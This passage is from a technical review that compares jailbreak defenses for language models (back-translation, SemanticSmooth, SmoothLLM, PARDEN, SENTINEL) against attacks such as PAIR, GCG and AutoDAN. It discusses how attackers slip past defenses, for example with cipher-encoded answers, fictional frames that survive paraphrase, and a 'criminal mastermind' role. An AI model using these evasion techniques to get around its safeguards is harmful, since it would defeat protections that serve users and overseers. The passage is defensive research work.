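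They then argue that rewriting makes L larger. If a jailbreak fails after k changes and the rewrite makes Δ of them, the noise needs to make only k − Δ. This assumes that a change by the rewriter does as much to stop a jailbreak as a random one. If that were true, a paraphrase that changes nearly every word would stop almost any jailbreak without noise. But Vicuna answered the detective prompt after the synonym rewrite and again after its own paraphrase. Their appendix also gives evidence against the assumption. They compared the model's numerical representations of a sample of prompts before and after treatment, and the representations changed more for prompts that still worked than for those that failed.

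SmoothLLM can base its certificate on the number of changed characters because its noise follows a known formula. No such formula describes a language model's rewrite, which is also influenced by the attacker's own words. The number of changes is also a poor guide to whether a frame survives. A paraphrase can replace a hundred words and still tell the model it is a detective, while deleting only the four words "You are a detective" can remove that frame.

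A recent certificate with a promising name has the same limitation. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, call their method Certified Semantic Smoothing, but it doesn't reword anything. It hides a random selection of the user's tokens from the model, takes a vote over many such copies, and fine-tunes the model to judge prompts with missing tokens. If the prompt has n tokens, each copy keeps k of them and the attacker has replaced r, then a copy contains none of the replaced tokens with probability

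ρ = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k).

In those copies, the attack can't have any effect. If ρ is large enough and the original vote was clear enough, the attacker can't change the outcome.

The published theorem is wrong, however. It requires the winning side's lead in the vote to exceed 1 − 2ρ, but its proof gives 2(1 − ρ). At the recommended setting, which keeps 70% of the tokens, the correct condition requires a lead of 140 percentage points, which is impossible. Suppose the attacker replaces one token with a trigger word that always makes the model comply. The trigger appears in 70% of the copies, so the attacker wins the vote however large the lead was before.

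Even if the theorem were correct, it could certify a prompt against at most seven replaced tokens at that setting, with all 100,000 copies in agreement. Cheng and colleagues report an average of 14.6. Their measured attack success rates could still be accurate, but the reported fall from 84.2% to 1.2% for GCG on Llama-3-8B comes without a valid guarantee.

A correct version of the proof would still guarantee little against semantic jailbreaks, because it covers a limited number of replaced tokens and a fictional frame adds whole sentences. The proof also could not be adapted to rewrites. It relies on the fact that two prompts that differ in a few tokens often produce identical copies once those tokens are hidden. When a language model does the rewriting, a single different word can change the entire output, and there is no known limit on how much.

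Pratap and colleagues note that SemanticSmooth makes no formal claim, but a defender can still estimate how reliable a vote is for a single prompt. By the standard method they describe, a defender needs at least six copies, all in agreement, to be 95% confident that the majority is not due to chance. With ten copies, at least nine must agree. This confidence applies only to the prompt tested, and an attacker can write a different one.

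## Inferring the request from the model's answer

Most of the rewrites so far start from the prompt, but back-translation, which Wang and colleagues proposed in February 2024, starts from the model's answer. A prompt written as a story about a baker may hide what the user wants, but an answer that lists flour, sugar and lemons makes it clear.

### The algorithm step by step

The user sends a prompt S to the target model M. The defense also needs a reconstruction model B, which can be M itself or a model that takes less compute to run.

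1. M answers S. Call this answer O.
2. If O is a refusal, the system returns a fixed refusal message and stops.
3. Otherwise, B reads O and guesses what the user asked for. This guess, S′, is the reconstructed prompt.
4. If S′ is a poor match for O, the system releases O and stops.
5. Otherwise, M answers S′. Call this second answer O′.
6. If O′ is a refusal, the system returns the fixed refusal message. If not, it releases O.

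B never receives S, so it can't follow any instructions in S. It is instructed to guess the request behind the answer and, if several are possible, to give the most harmful one. The user never receives O′, so the system can stop generating it once it is clear whether M is refusing. The refusal message is always the same, to avoid giving an attacker hints for the next prompt.

The system's list of refusal phrases includes "illegal" and "unethical", so step 2 blocks a harmful answer that contains either word before B guesses the prompt. Wang and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so some of the defense's success may come from the phrase list rather than the reconstructed prompts.

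### The likelihood filter

B sometimes guesses a request that doesn't fit the answer, and a wrong guess could make the system refuse a harmless prompt. Step 4 exists to prevent this. It measures how likely M would be to write the first N tokens of O if the prompt had been S′:

ℓ = (1/N) · Σ log P(Oᵢ | S′, O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to N.

Here Oᵢ is the i-th token of the answer, and P is the probability that M assigns to it after S′ and the earlier tokens. Wang and colleagues use N = 150 and release the answer if ℓ is −2.0 or lower. With natural logarithms, S′ counts as a match if the geometric mean of the token probabilities is above e⁻², or about 0.135.

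A geometric mean is sensitive to unlikely tokens. If half the tokens have probability 0.9 and the other half 0.02, their ordinary average is 0.46, but ℓ is about −2.01, so the system would treat S′ as a poor match.

If S′ is a plain harmful request and M is well trained, a refusal is by far the most likely reply, and an answer that opens with "Sure" is very unlikely. This could make M unsuitable for the measurement, but averaging over 150 tokens mostly solves the problem. An opening token with a probability of one in a million lowers ℓ by only 0.09, and later tokens are easier to predict because M is also given the start of the answer. For the same reason, the filter probably lets some wrong guesses through. The first half of a cake recipe makes the second half fairly predictable, whatever the prompt was.

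When the filter finds a poor match, it releases the original answer, so a failed reconstruction lets a jailbreak through. A more cautious system could refuse instead, but it would also refuse more harmless requests. Against transferred PAIR prompts on Vicuna-13B, the defense success rate was 94% both without the filter and with the threshold at −2.0, and 90% at −1.0, which requires a geometric mean of about 0.37. If this test used the usual 50 requests, the drop is two prompts.

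The filter therefore did not measurably reduce protection at −2.0, but Wang and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison with an adaptive attack, which could search for answers that the filter releases. They used the filter only on Llama 2 and Vicuna because they had no access to GPT-3.5's token probabilities.

### A heist plan and its reconstruction

Wang and colleagues give an example that begins with a request for a plan to steal from a charity. PAIR turned this into a prompt that casts the model as a criminal mastermind, leaves the target and the amount blank, and dictates the opening words of the reply. GPT-3.5 wrote a plan in response to this prompt, to a version scrambled by SmoothLLM, and to a paraphrase that called the mastermind an "accomplished criminal strategist".

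B inferred the request "Steal from a high-value target" from the original answer. GPT-3.5 refused this request, so the system refused the original prompt. The inferred request omits the mastermind and the dictated opening because the plan makes sense without them. It also omits the charity, which PAIR had already removed. Back-translation only has to produce a request close enough to the attacker's real one that the model refuses it. Here the inferred request was blunter than the prompt, which had asked for a plan rather than ordering a theft.

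In a second example, a GCG suffix happened to contain the word "Website", and Vicuna explained how to steal from the charity's website. B inferred a request to steal from the website, and Vicuna refused it. Paraphrasing also stopped this jailbreak, though SmoothLLM didn't. Paraphrasing therefore removed the nonsense suffix in this example but kept the role in the first, while back-translation removed both.

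### Answers that hide the request

The argument for back-translation has three premises: a harmful answer reveals the request behind it, the reconstructed prompt does not contain the attacker's wording, and the model refuses harmful requests that are stated plainly.

The premise about answers is plausible because an answer usually has to contain the harmful information to be useful to the attacker. Working from the answer also makes special training unnecessary. To train models to infer intent, *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) used examples written by GPT-4.1, which had to be given the harmful request that each jailbreak concealed. B isn't given that request but can infer it from the answer.

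The answer may not reveal the request if a jailbreak gets the model to reply in a code that the attacker can decode. B may find only gibberish and guess something harmless, such as a request for random letters. Whether M accepts that request or the filter finds that it doesn't match the answer, the system releases the answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their reconstruction model may not be able to handle ciphers. A defender could have a model decode the answer first, but this works only if the model recognizes the code.

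Other answers are harmful only because of what the user plans to do with them. Zhang, Zhang and Foerster (2024), in *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?*, found that a related defense often missed such answers, including fake reviews. A fake restaurant review looks like a real one, so the obvious reconstruction is "Write a restaurant review". They doubt that this should count as a failure, because the user could have lied about the purpose and received the same text. The problem still limits what any defense can infer from the answer alone.

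A fictional frame can also carry over into the answer. If the model replies with a baker's monologue, B may infer "Write a monologue in which a baker explains how to make a lemon cake". This request keeps the frame in plainer words, and the model might comply again. B is told to choose the most harmful request, which helps here because "How do I make a lemon cake?" would also explain much of the monologue. In the heist example, the answer was an ordinary plan under headings, with little trace of the mastermind. Back-translation should work best against frames like this, which get the model to answer but don't shape the answer much.

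### The attacker's influence on the reconstruction

B doesn't read the attacker's prompt, but the attacker can still influence B through the answer. In the GCG example, the word "Website" passed from the suffix into the answer and then into the reconstructed prompt. This was accidental and harmless, but an attacker could deliberately ask for an answer in a particular format, or for an introduction that makes the request look innocent.

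Zhang and colleagues argue that a model's answers are safer to check than jailbreak prompts because they are more typical and better structured. This is true when the prompt contains a nonsense suffix, which rarely reappears in the answer. The argument is less convincing for semantic jailbreaks, which are already in ordinary prose and can specify the form of the answer. Even so, the attacker has to get the model to write an answer that is both harmful and misleading about the request, which is harder than writing a misleading prompt.

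### Models that accept the plain request

Back-translation relies on the model's existing ability to refuse. If M would answer the plain harmful request, it will also answer the reconstructed prompt, and the system will release the original answer. Wang and colleagues therefore say that the defense may not work for models without safety training.

Vicuna has relatively weak safety training, but it refuses most plain harmful requests. Back-translation stopped about 43 of the 46 transferred PAIR prompts that otherwise worked on it. Except when the phrase list blocks an answer at once, the defense stops an attack only if every step works. B must therefore have produced a recognizably harmful request at least about 93% of the time, and Vicuna must have refused such requests at least that often. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that the smaller Vicuna-7B accepted only 5% of plain harmful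 requests.

A defender could also have a better-trained model answer S′. Wang and colleagues always use the target model for this step, but the algorithm doesn't require it. The second model's response would only be used to check for a refusal. If it didn't refuse, the user would still get the target model's original answer.

### Results on models from 2023

The main tests used 50 harmful requests and three target models, with Vicuna-13B as the reconstruction model. Against GCG, back-translation had a defense success rate of 98–100%, but SmoothLLM and paraphrasing also did well. The defenses differed much more on readable jailbreaks. The table gives defense success rates. "Direct check" means the target model rates the harmfulness of its own answer.

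| Attack and model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Paraphrase | Direct check | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive PAIR, GPT-3.5 | 36% | 28% | 64% | 46% | 76% |
| Adaptive PAIR, Llama 2-13B | 64% | 82% | 54% | 68% | 94% |
| Adaptive PAIR, Vicuna-13B | 8% | 2% | 4% | 6% | 56% |
| AutoDAN, GPT-3.5 | 64% | 64% | 72% | 96% | 98% |
| AutoDAN, Llama 2-13B | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
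| AutoDAN, Vicuna-13B | 4% | 24% | 30% | 12% | 96% |
| PAP, GPT-3.5 | 8% | 20% | 38% | 30% | 70% |

The advantage on Vicuna is far too large to be due to chance. On GPT-3.5, back-translation and paraphrasing differ by only six prompts under adaptive PAIR, which could be due to chance. The AutoDAN and PAP prompts were all transfer attacks. PAIR used Vicuna-13B to write its prompts, and a stronger attacker model might have found more successful ones.

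An adaptive attack can succeed against a defense that rarely fails because it can try many times. PAIR had up to 60 tries per request. If each try had the same independent chance p of success, the defense success rate would be (1 − p)⁶⁰. Back-translation's 56% on Vicuna would then correspond to p ≈ 1%, and SmoothLLM's 2% to p ≈ 6%. At about 1% per try, 300 tries would reduce back-translation's rate to about 6%. This estimate is rough because some requests are harder than others and PAIR uses failed tries to improve later ones, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

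Counting only a harm rating of 10 as a jailbreak probably helped SmoothLLM and paraphrasing more than it helped back-translation. Those two defenses answer an altered prompt, and their answers may be slightly less detailed as a result, while back-translation returns either the original answer or a refusal. The stricter rule used for PAP may partly explain why all four defenses did relatively badly against that attack.

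Back-translation wasn't always the best defense that Wang and colleagues tried. In an appendix, they compare it with showing the model one example of a refusal before the user's prompt. The refusal example had a success rate of 90% against PAP, compared with 70% for back-translation, and 98% against transferred PAIR prompts on GPT-3.5, compared with 88% for back-translation. But it was much less consistent, succeeding only 12% of the time against adaptive PAIR on Vicuna and 22% against AutoDAN.

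They also tried different reconstruction models, with Vicuna-13B as the target in every case:

| Reconstruction model | GCG | PAIR, transferred | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Llama 2-13B | 98% | 94% | 96% |
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 94% | 92% |

They conclude that the choice of reconstruction model hardly matters and that a small one is good enough. The largest difference in the table is three prompts out of 50, and Vicuna with AutoDAN scored 96% in the main test but 92% here, so results can vary by two prompts between runs. However, they left out adaptive PAIR because of its cost. Guessing the request behind a straightforward answer is easy, but a stronger reconstruction model might matter more when the attacker is trying to mislead it.

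### Asking whether the answer is harmful

A system that already has the answer could simply ask a model whether that answer is harmful. Wang and colleagues tested this direct check by having the target model rate its own answer from 1 to 10 for violations of ethical, legal or safety guidelines. For GPT-3.5, a rating of 5 or more led to a refusal. Llama 2 and Vicuna rated most harmless answers as unethical or illegal, so Wang and colleagues set the threshold for those models at 10. Against adaptive PAIR, the direct check protected Vicuna no better than having no defense at all.

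Zhang and colleagues argue that a model may refuse a request even if it would misjudge the same content when asked for a label, because safety training gives it many examples of refusing requests but few or none of labeling text as harmful. Back-translation and their own defense, PARDEN, both rely on refusals. PARDEN asks the model to repeat its answer. If the model does, the system releases the original answer. If it refuses, the system treats the answer as harmful.

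PARDEN tells the two apart with a BLEU score, a measure from machine translation of how many short word sequences two texts share. Identical texts score 1. Harmless answers from Llama 2-7B scored 0.95 on average when the model repeated them, and harmful ones scored 0.44. Zhang and colleagues got the best results when the model repeated only the first 60 tokens of an answer, because small errors build up in longer repetitions.

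"PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?" compares PARDEN with asking Llama 2-7B whether its answer was harmful. When both methods were set to catch 90% of harmful answers, the direct question wrongly flagged 24.8% of harmless answers, while PARDEN wrongly flagged 2.0%. Most of the harmful answers were produced by starting the model's reply with words of agreement, because GCG had jailbroken the model on only 60 of 520 requests. This shouldn't matter much, since PARDEN works only on the answer, but it means that few of the answers came from prompts designed to mislead a checker.

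PARDEN also works poorly when the checking model hasn't learned to refuse. With Mistral-7B as the checker, catching 90% of harmful answers meant flagging every harmless one in four of five tests. But when Llama 2 checked Mistral's answers to harmful requests, it flagged only 7.4% of harmless answers. This supports using a better-trained model for the second answer in back-translation too.

Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested both kinds of check on Llama-3.1-8B, with nine attacks and 50 harmful requests. The average attack success rate was 34% without a defense, 18% with self-evaluation and 5% with PARDEN. PARDEN stopped every AutoDAN attack, while self-evaluation let 44% through. Self-evaluation did better against PAIR, which succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 16% against PARDEN.

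Both checks also reduced the success rate of a cipher attack from 40% to zero. PARDEN may have succeeded here by accident. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that models repeat gibberish badly, so an enciphered answer would get a low BLEU score even if the model didn't recognize it as harmful. Back-translation lacks this advantage because its filter is more likely to release a strange answer.

Another result in *SoK* is a reason to be cautious about these figures. On Qwen3.5-4B, PARDEN apparently raised the success rate of plainly worded harmful requests from 4% to 44%. A check that only withholds answers can't raise the success rate, so probably either the implementation returned something other than the original answer or the judge misclassified its output.

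### A retest on newer models

Asking a model for a label may have become more reliable since 2024. In December 2025, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, compared several ways of detecting harmful prompts on eight open models from the Llama 3.1, Phi-4, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts that a method catches (recall) with the share of its alarms that are correct (precision):

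F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Back-translation scored between 45.7 and 78.5 out of 100 across eight models. Asking the same models directly whether the prompt was harmful did better on every one, with scores between 82.9 and 86.7. SelfDefend, which runs such a check alongside the normal answer, scored between 75.0 and 85.5. Yang and colleagues' own method, which compares how likely the model is to begin its reply with a refusal or with agreement, scored between 78.6 and 86.1.

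These results are evidence against back-translation as a general detector, but weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because only one of the five prompt collections focuses on jailbreaks and the scores are averages over all five. The others include offensive or violent text to which a model can give a harmless reply. For example, if a user writes something hateful and the model calmly corrects it, B would infer a harmless request from the reply. The benchmark would count this as a missed harmful prompt, even though the system released nothing harmful.

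Missed prompts of this kind could explain much of the gap. A method that caught half of all harmful prompts and flagged no harmless ones would have an F1 score of 67, close to back-translation's average of about 65.

The comparison still weakens one argument for back-translation. If newer models can label prompts accurately, there is less need to infer a request and wait for a refusal. In Yin and colleagues' results, too, a direct check of the prompt provided most of the protection against PAIR. However, a direct check exposes the checker to the attacker's wording, which back-translation avoids. Yang and colleagues didn't run the fairest test, an adaptive attack on both methods with the same recent model.

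### Agents that infer prompts

*AutoDefense* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), released a month after back-translation, uses inferred prompts as evidence for judging the answer directly. It divides the work among several language-model agents that receive only the answer. One agent describes the intention behind the answer, a second infers which prompts, without any jailbreak, could have led to it, and a third reads both analyses and decides whether the answer is acceptable. The target model never answers the inferred prompts, so the decision depends on the third agent's judgment rather than on a refusal.

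Zeng and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 with a handwritten jailbreak that forbids common refusal words and dictates the start of the reply. With Llama 2-13B in all three roles, the attack success rate fell from 56% to 8%. Simply asking whether the answer was harmful reduced it only to 44%. Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe text, reduced it to 29% when given the answer alone and to 21% when also given the prompt. Knowing the request evidently helps judge an answer, which is a good reason to reconstruct the request when the original prompt might mislead the judge.

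It is harder to say how much the inferred prompts contributed. A single agent that went through the same three steps did almost as well, with an attack success rate of 9%, and no version left out the inference step. A weakly trained model is a problem here too, since 26% of the attacks still succeeded against three agents based on Vicuna-13B.

In one variant, Zeng and colleagues gave Llama Guard both the inferred prompts and the answer. This made the system much less likely to refuse harmless requests but raised the attack success rate from 3% to 11% with Llama 2-7B agents. All the attacks were transfer attacks.

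### Matching the prompt with the answer

SENTINEL, a more recent defense, shares back-translation's premise. In *Reactivating Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's answer tends to match what the attacker really wants, however complicated the prompt is. SENTINEL looks for parts of the prompt and the answer that have similar meanings, rather than having a model guess the request. In the baker example, the lemon cake would appear in both the prompt and the answer, while the stage play might appear only in the prompt.

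The method divides the prompt and the answer into short overlapping phrases and represents each as a list of numbers from inside the model. It then gives weight pᵢ to phrase i of the prompt and weight qⱼ to phrase j of the answer, and chooses the weights that minimize

Σ pᵢ qⱼ d(xᵢ, yⱼ) − α · [Σ pᵢ pₖ d(xᵢ, xₖ) + Σ qⱼ qₗ d(yⱼ, yₗ)],

where d is the squared distance between two phrases. The first sum is small when the weight goes to prompt phrases xᵢ and answer phrases yⱼ with similar meanings. The sums in brackets reward variety, so that the weight doesn't all end up on one phrase. The constant α sets the balance.

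SENTINEL keeps the words with the most weight and measures how strongly they activate a pattern inside the model that is associated with refusals. If this score is well above the usual level for harmless prompts, SENTINEL stops the answer. It repeats the check while the model is writing, so it can often intervene after a few words, whereas back-translation runs only once the answer is complete.

On Vicuna-7B, SENTINEL reduced PAIR's success rate from 67% to 7% and AutoDAN's from 85% to 3%. On Mistral-7B, it reduced PAIR's from 67% to 2%. PARDEN had failed in an earlier test that used Mistral as the checker, because the model didn't refuse. SENTINEL relies on an internal difference between harmful and harmless requests, which a weakly trained model may still have even when it doesn't refuse. Only someone who runs the model can use SENTINEL, because it needs access to the model's internals.

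Chen and colleagues also tested an attack that breaks the harmful request into a puzzle. The model's answer can reveal the request even if no part of the prompt states it openly. SENTINEL reduced this attack's success rate from 14% to 5% on Vicuna and from 12% to 2% on Llama 2-7B. The undefended rates were already low because the models often failed to solve the puzzle.

Their adaptive attack tests more directly whether answers reveal requests. The attacker had full access to Vicuna-7B and tuned an added suffix to shift the weight away from the words of the harmful request. When the suffix only had to make the model begin by agreeing, it hid the request, but the answers were mostly off topic or gibberish. When it also had to keep the answer on topic, the request was easy to recover. The attack success rate was below 7% in both cases.

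This is good evidence that it is hard to hide the request while getting a useful answer in plain language. But the attack targeted the matching step and wasn't designed to lower the harmfulness score that the decision depends on. It also didn't include requests for enciphered answers, which would interfere with the matching itself. Chen and colleagues show that SENTINEL resists this white-box attack, but a different attack with the same access might still succeed.

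### When the harm comes before the answer

If the model works as an agent, a check on its final answer can come too late, because the agent may already have sent a message or changed a file. Mia and colleagues list back-translation among the defenses with this limitation, but they tested only self-evaluation, on agents under an attack that spreads a harmful task over several steps. No harmful final answers got through, but 94% of the agents' plans were unsafe. To prevent harmful actions, a defender would have to infer the request from each plan or action before the agent carries it out. That would be harder than inferring it from a complete answer, since a single step, such as looking up an address, may fit many harmless requests.

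## Whether rewriting stops semantic jailbreaks better than character noise

Ji and colleagues argue that rewriting a semantic jailbreak can remove the attacker's framing and leave a request that the model will refuse. Pratap and colleagues argue instead that the framing is part of the meaning, so a rewrite that preserves the meaning also preserves the attack.

Each argument may be right about a different kind of rewrite. A faithful paraphrase keeps both the frame and the request, as Pratap and colleagues say. Their argument doesn't cover a summary that drops the story, which isn't faithful even though Ji and colleagues describe all seven of their rewrites as preserving meaning. Pratap and colleagues also recommend looking for rewrites that neutralize the attacker's goal instead of rewording it.

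Comparing transfer and adaptive attacks can help show how much a jailbreak depends on its frame and how much on lucky wording. If it depends mainly on wording, mild rewrites should help against transfer attacks but lose most of their effect against adaptive ones, because the attacker can search for a phrasing that survives rewriting. If it depends mainly on the frame, only rewrites that remove the frame should help much, and they should keep some of their effect against adaptive attacks.

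### Adaptive attacks on SemanticSmooth

Ji and colleagues ran adaptive versions of PAIR and PromptRS on Vicuna-13B, Llama 2-7B and GPT-3.5. Every smoothing defense used ten copies, and the character noise affected 10% of the prompt. PAIR is the better test here, because PromptRS adds a suffix found by random search to its handwritten template. These are the attack success rates in percent:

| Defense | PAIR, Vicuna | PAIR, Llama 2 | PAIR, GPT-3.5 | PromptRS, Vicuna | PromptRS, Llama 2 | PromptRS, GPT-3.5 |
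|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 19.3 | 57.3 | 94.0 | 32.7 | 85.3 |
| **Swap noise** | **48.7** | **6.0** | **39.3** | **37.3** | **15.3** | **24.0** |
| Spelling | 61.3 | 15.3 | 51.3 | 66.7 | 19.3 | 38.0 |
| Tense | 64.0 | 11.3 | 50.7 | 58.0 | 20.7 | 36.7 |
| Synonyms | 56.7 | 8.7 | 42.7 | 58.7 | 16.0 | 28.0 |
| Translation | 63.3 | 9.3 | 45.3 | 54.7 | 28.7 | 29.3 |
| Paraphrase | 67.3 | 10.7 | 40.7 | 46.7 | 15.3 | 26.7 |
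| Layout | 47.3 | 5.3 | 29.3 | 36.0 | 10.7 | 16.0 |
| Summary | 41.3 | 4.7 | 28.0 | 26.7 | 9.3 | 12.7 |
| Random choice | 58.7 | 8.7 | 42.0 | 51.3 | 18.0 | 28.0 |
| Learned choice | 36.0 | 2.7 | 22.0 | 22.7 | 7.3 | 10.7 |

Layout changes, summaries and the learned choice beat swap noise in all six columns. The other five kinds of rewrite and the random choice never beat it, although paraphrasing ties with it in one.

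The percentages are consistent with 150 requests per column, or 900 attacks in total. Of these, 256 succeeded against swap noise, 217 against layout changes, 184 against summaries and 152 against the learned choice. The advantage of layout changes over swap noise is doubtful, since it amounts to only two requests for PAIR on Vicuna. The advantages of summaries and the learned choice are too large and consistent to be chance.

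Swap noise was also the strongest of the three types of noise in every column. Insert noise did much worse. PAIR succeeded against it on 64.7% of requests to Vicuna, and even the random choice of rewrites beat it in all six columns. So the milder rewrites lose to the best type of character noise, but not to every type.

Misspellings stop more of the readable jailbreaks than a paraphrase does, probably because random swaps destroy some of the prompt, while a paraphraser tries to keep everything in it. In Ji and colleagues' example of the detective and the poisoned businessman, Vicuna refused the copy with swapped characters but answered five of its own seven rewrites, as well as the copies with insert and patch noise. The example has only one answer per version, but it matches the table.

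Voting over paraphrases added nothing against PAIR. On Vicuna, the attack success rate was 65.3% with a single paraphrase by GPT-3.5 and 67.3% with a vote over ten paraphrases by Vicuna itself. This would be expected if all ten paraphrases kept the same frame.

The adaptive attacks were probably weak. Without a defense, an adaptive attack is the same as a transfer attack, so the undefended success rates should match. But PAIR succeeded on 93.7% of requests to undefended Vicuna in the transfer tests and on 74.7% in the adaptive ones. On Llama 2, the rates were 83.3% and 19.3%. Ji and colleagues don't explain the gap. One possible cause is a shorter search.

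SmoothLLM, which adds character noise, and a single paraphrase both failed almost completely in Wang and colleagues' adaptive PAIR test on Vicuna, so noise and mild rewriting might differ little against a stronger search. Lin and colleagues did find that rewriting helped when it followed noise. On Vicuna-7B, adaptive PAIR succeeded 60% of the time against SmoothLLM but 40% against noise followed by a randomly chosen rewrite.

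### Transfer attacks on SemanticSmooth

The transfer results make rewriting look better. The table gives success rates in percent for PAIR and for two sets of handwritten jailbreaks, DAN and StrongREJECT:

| Defense | PAIR, Vicuna | PAIR, Llama 2 | PAIR, GPT-3.5 | DAN, Vicuna | StrongREJECT, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7 | 83.3 | 76.0 | 42.7 | 36.7 |
| **Swap noise** | **50.0** | **36.7** | **33.7** | **19.3** | **16.7** |
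| Translation | 49.3 | 63.3 | 37.3 | 20.7 | 12.0 |
| Paraphrase | 44.0 | 49.3 | 38.7 | 19.3 | 33.3 |
| Layout | 31.3 | 36.7 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 14.7 |
| Summary | 26.7 | 29.3 | 8.7 | 14.0 | 10.7 |
| Random choice | 46.7 | 47.3 | 30.7 | 22.7 | 22.0 |
| Learned choice | 22.0 | 27.3 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 8.0 |

Against PAIR on Vicuna, paraphrasing, translation and the random choice all did slightly better than swap noise in this test. All three did worse than noise in the adaptive test. On Llama 2, they did worse than noise even against transferred prompts. Ji and colleagues attribute some of the problems on Llama 2 to the model following the rewriting instructions less well.

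Because the undefended rates differ, it helps to divide each defended rate on Vicuna by the undefended rate from the same test:

| Defense | PAIR, transfer | PAIR, adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Swap noise | 53% | 65% |
| Paraphrase | 47% | 90% |
| Translation | 53% | 85% |
| Layout | 33% | 63% |
| Summary | 28% | 55% |
| Learned choice | 23% | 48% |

Paraphrasing removes about half of PAIR's success in the transfer test but only a tenth in the adaptive test. This is consistent with paraphrasing mostly disrupting wording that happened to work, which an attacker can replace. Summaries and the learned choice also become less effective in the adaptive test, but they still remove about half of PAIR's success. The frame therefore seems to matter too, and some rewrites weaken it.

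The advantage of summaries over swap noise shrinks under adaptive attacks, however. On Vicuna, summaries beat swap noise by 23 percentage points in the transfer test and by 7 in the adaptive one. On GPT-3.5, the lead falls from 25 points to 11. Transfer tests therefore exaggerate the advantage of summaries, and they can even reverse the ranking of paraphrasing and noise.

Which defense does better can also depend on the judge. By the main measure, PAIR succeeds slightly more often against paraphrasing than against swap noise on GPT-3.5. Ji and colleagues also had GPT-4 score the answers from 0 to 1, based on whether each one is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is. By this measure, paraphrasing does better, at 0.15 compared with 0.28 for swap noise. Summaries score 0.05, so their advantage holds under both judges.

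### An audit with readable jailbreaks and newer models

Pratap and colleagues tested SmoothLLM on six open models as part of a larger audit that also included rewriting. They used 100 readable jailbreaks, some they wrote themselves and others from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub, Discord and research papers. The prompts use fictional roles, invented personas, hypothetical scenarios, rewording and altered instructions. Nobody had adapted them to the defenses. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, labeled the answers, and three people checked a sample of its labels.

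Besides SmoothLLM and a perplexity filter, the audit covers three defenses against single prompts:

- **Semantic smoothing**, a version of SemanticSmooth, votes over seven rewrites.
- **Self-denoised smoothing** hides 30% of the words, has the model fill the gaps, and votes over seven such copies.
- **Erase-and-check** deletes text from the end of the prompt and blocks the prompt if a filter flags any shortened version.

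These are the attack success rates in percent:

| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Semantic smoothing | Self-denoised | Erase-and-check | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0 | 4 | 1.5 | 0 | 11 | 1.2 |
| Phi-4 14B | 24 | 38 | 32 | 36 | 20 | 11 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56 | 49 | 62.5 | 28 | 43 | 52 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
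| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Mean** | **13.33** | **15.17** | **16.00** | **10.66** | **13.16** | **11.53** |

Neither semantic smoothing nor character noise is clearly better overall. Semantic smoothing raised the mean by 2.67 points, slightly more than SmoothLLM's character noise did. The comparison depends mostly on Phi-4 and Granite, because the other four models refused every prompt without a defense. Semantic smoothing did better than character noise on Phi-4 (32% against 38%) and worse on Granite (62.5% against 49%).

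The increases over no defense could easily be due to chance. If every conversation is independent, p is about 0.15 for Phi-4 and 0.28 for Granite. The actual uncertainty is probably larger, because semantic smoothing has 200 conversations per model but only 100 prompts, so each prompt probably ran twice.

Other columns also suggest that the results vary a lot between runs. A filter that only blocks prompts can't make a model answer a prompt it would otherwise refuse. Yet the attack success rate rose from 0% to 11% on DeepSeek with erase-and-check, and from 0% to 5% on Gemma with the perplexity filter. These increases must come from randomness in the answers, errors by the judge or a fault in the implementation. Changes of 6 to 8 points on Phi-4 and Granite are therefore weak evidence that semantic smoothing does harm.

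These results are better evidence that semantic smoothing doesn't help much. Averaged over those two models, the success rate was 40% without a defense and 47% with smoothing. If smoothing really reduced the rate to 20%, a result this high would be very unlikely to occur by chance. In Ji and colleagues' tests, choosing rewrites at random reduced the success rate of handwritten jailbreaks on Vicuna to about 20%.

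Self-denoised smoothing had the lowest mean attack success rate, entirely because it halved the rate on Granite. This defense damages part of the prompt, as character noise does, and then repairs the text, as a rewriter does. Pratap and colleagues suggest that hiding words sometimes removed enough of the role-play to help Granite refuse. But the success rate on Phi-4 rose from 24% to 36%, so this method isn't dependable either.

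### Unanimous votes and missing summaries

Pratap and colleagues predicted before looking at the data that votes would cluster, with either all or none of a prompt's rewrites jailbreaking the model. They report that this happened with semantic smoothing, but they don't give the vote counts.

If seven copies were independent and each had a 50% chance of jailbreaking the model, only one prompt in 64 would get a unanimous vote. Clustering therefore means that the outcome depends mostly on something all the rewrites share, possibly the frame and the request. But the rewrites could also have been nearly identical, so clustering alone doesn't prove that the attack worked because of its meaning.

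The defense failed because the model complied with too many of the rewrites. More copies wouldn't solve the problem, since seven are already enough to make a unanimous vote convincing.

Ji and colleagues got their good results from summaries, layout changes and the learned choice among rewrites, so it matters which rewrites the audit used. Pratap and colleagues list all seven kinds, including summaries and layout changes, and describe the network that chooses among them. But they say only that their own setup used seven copies per prompt. This suggests one copy of each kind, though they don't confirm it.

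They don't report training or running the network either. They selected defenses that work with an unmodified local model and no fine-tuning, and the network would have needed its own training on jailbreaks and harmless prompts. The audit therefore seems to have tested something close to Ji and colleagues' random choice, which also did worse than swap noise in the adaptive tests. The audit's results aren't evidence against the learned choice or a vote over ten summaries.

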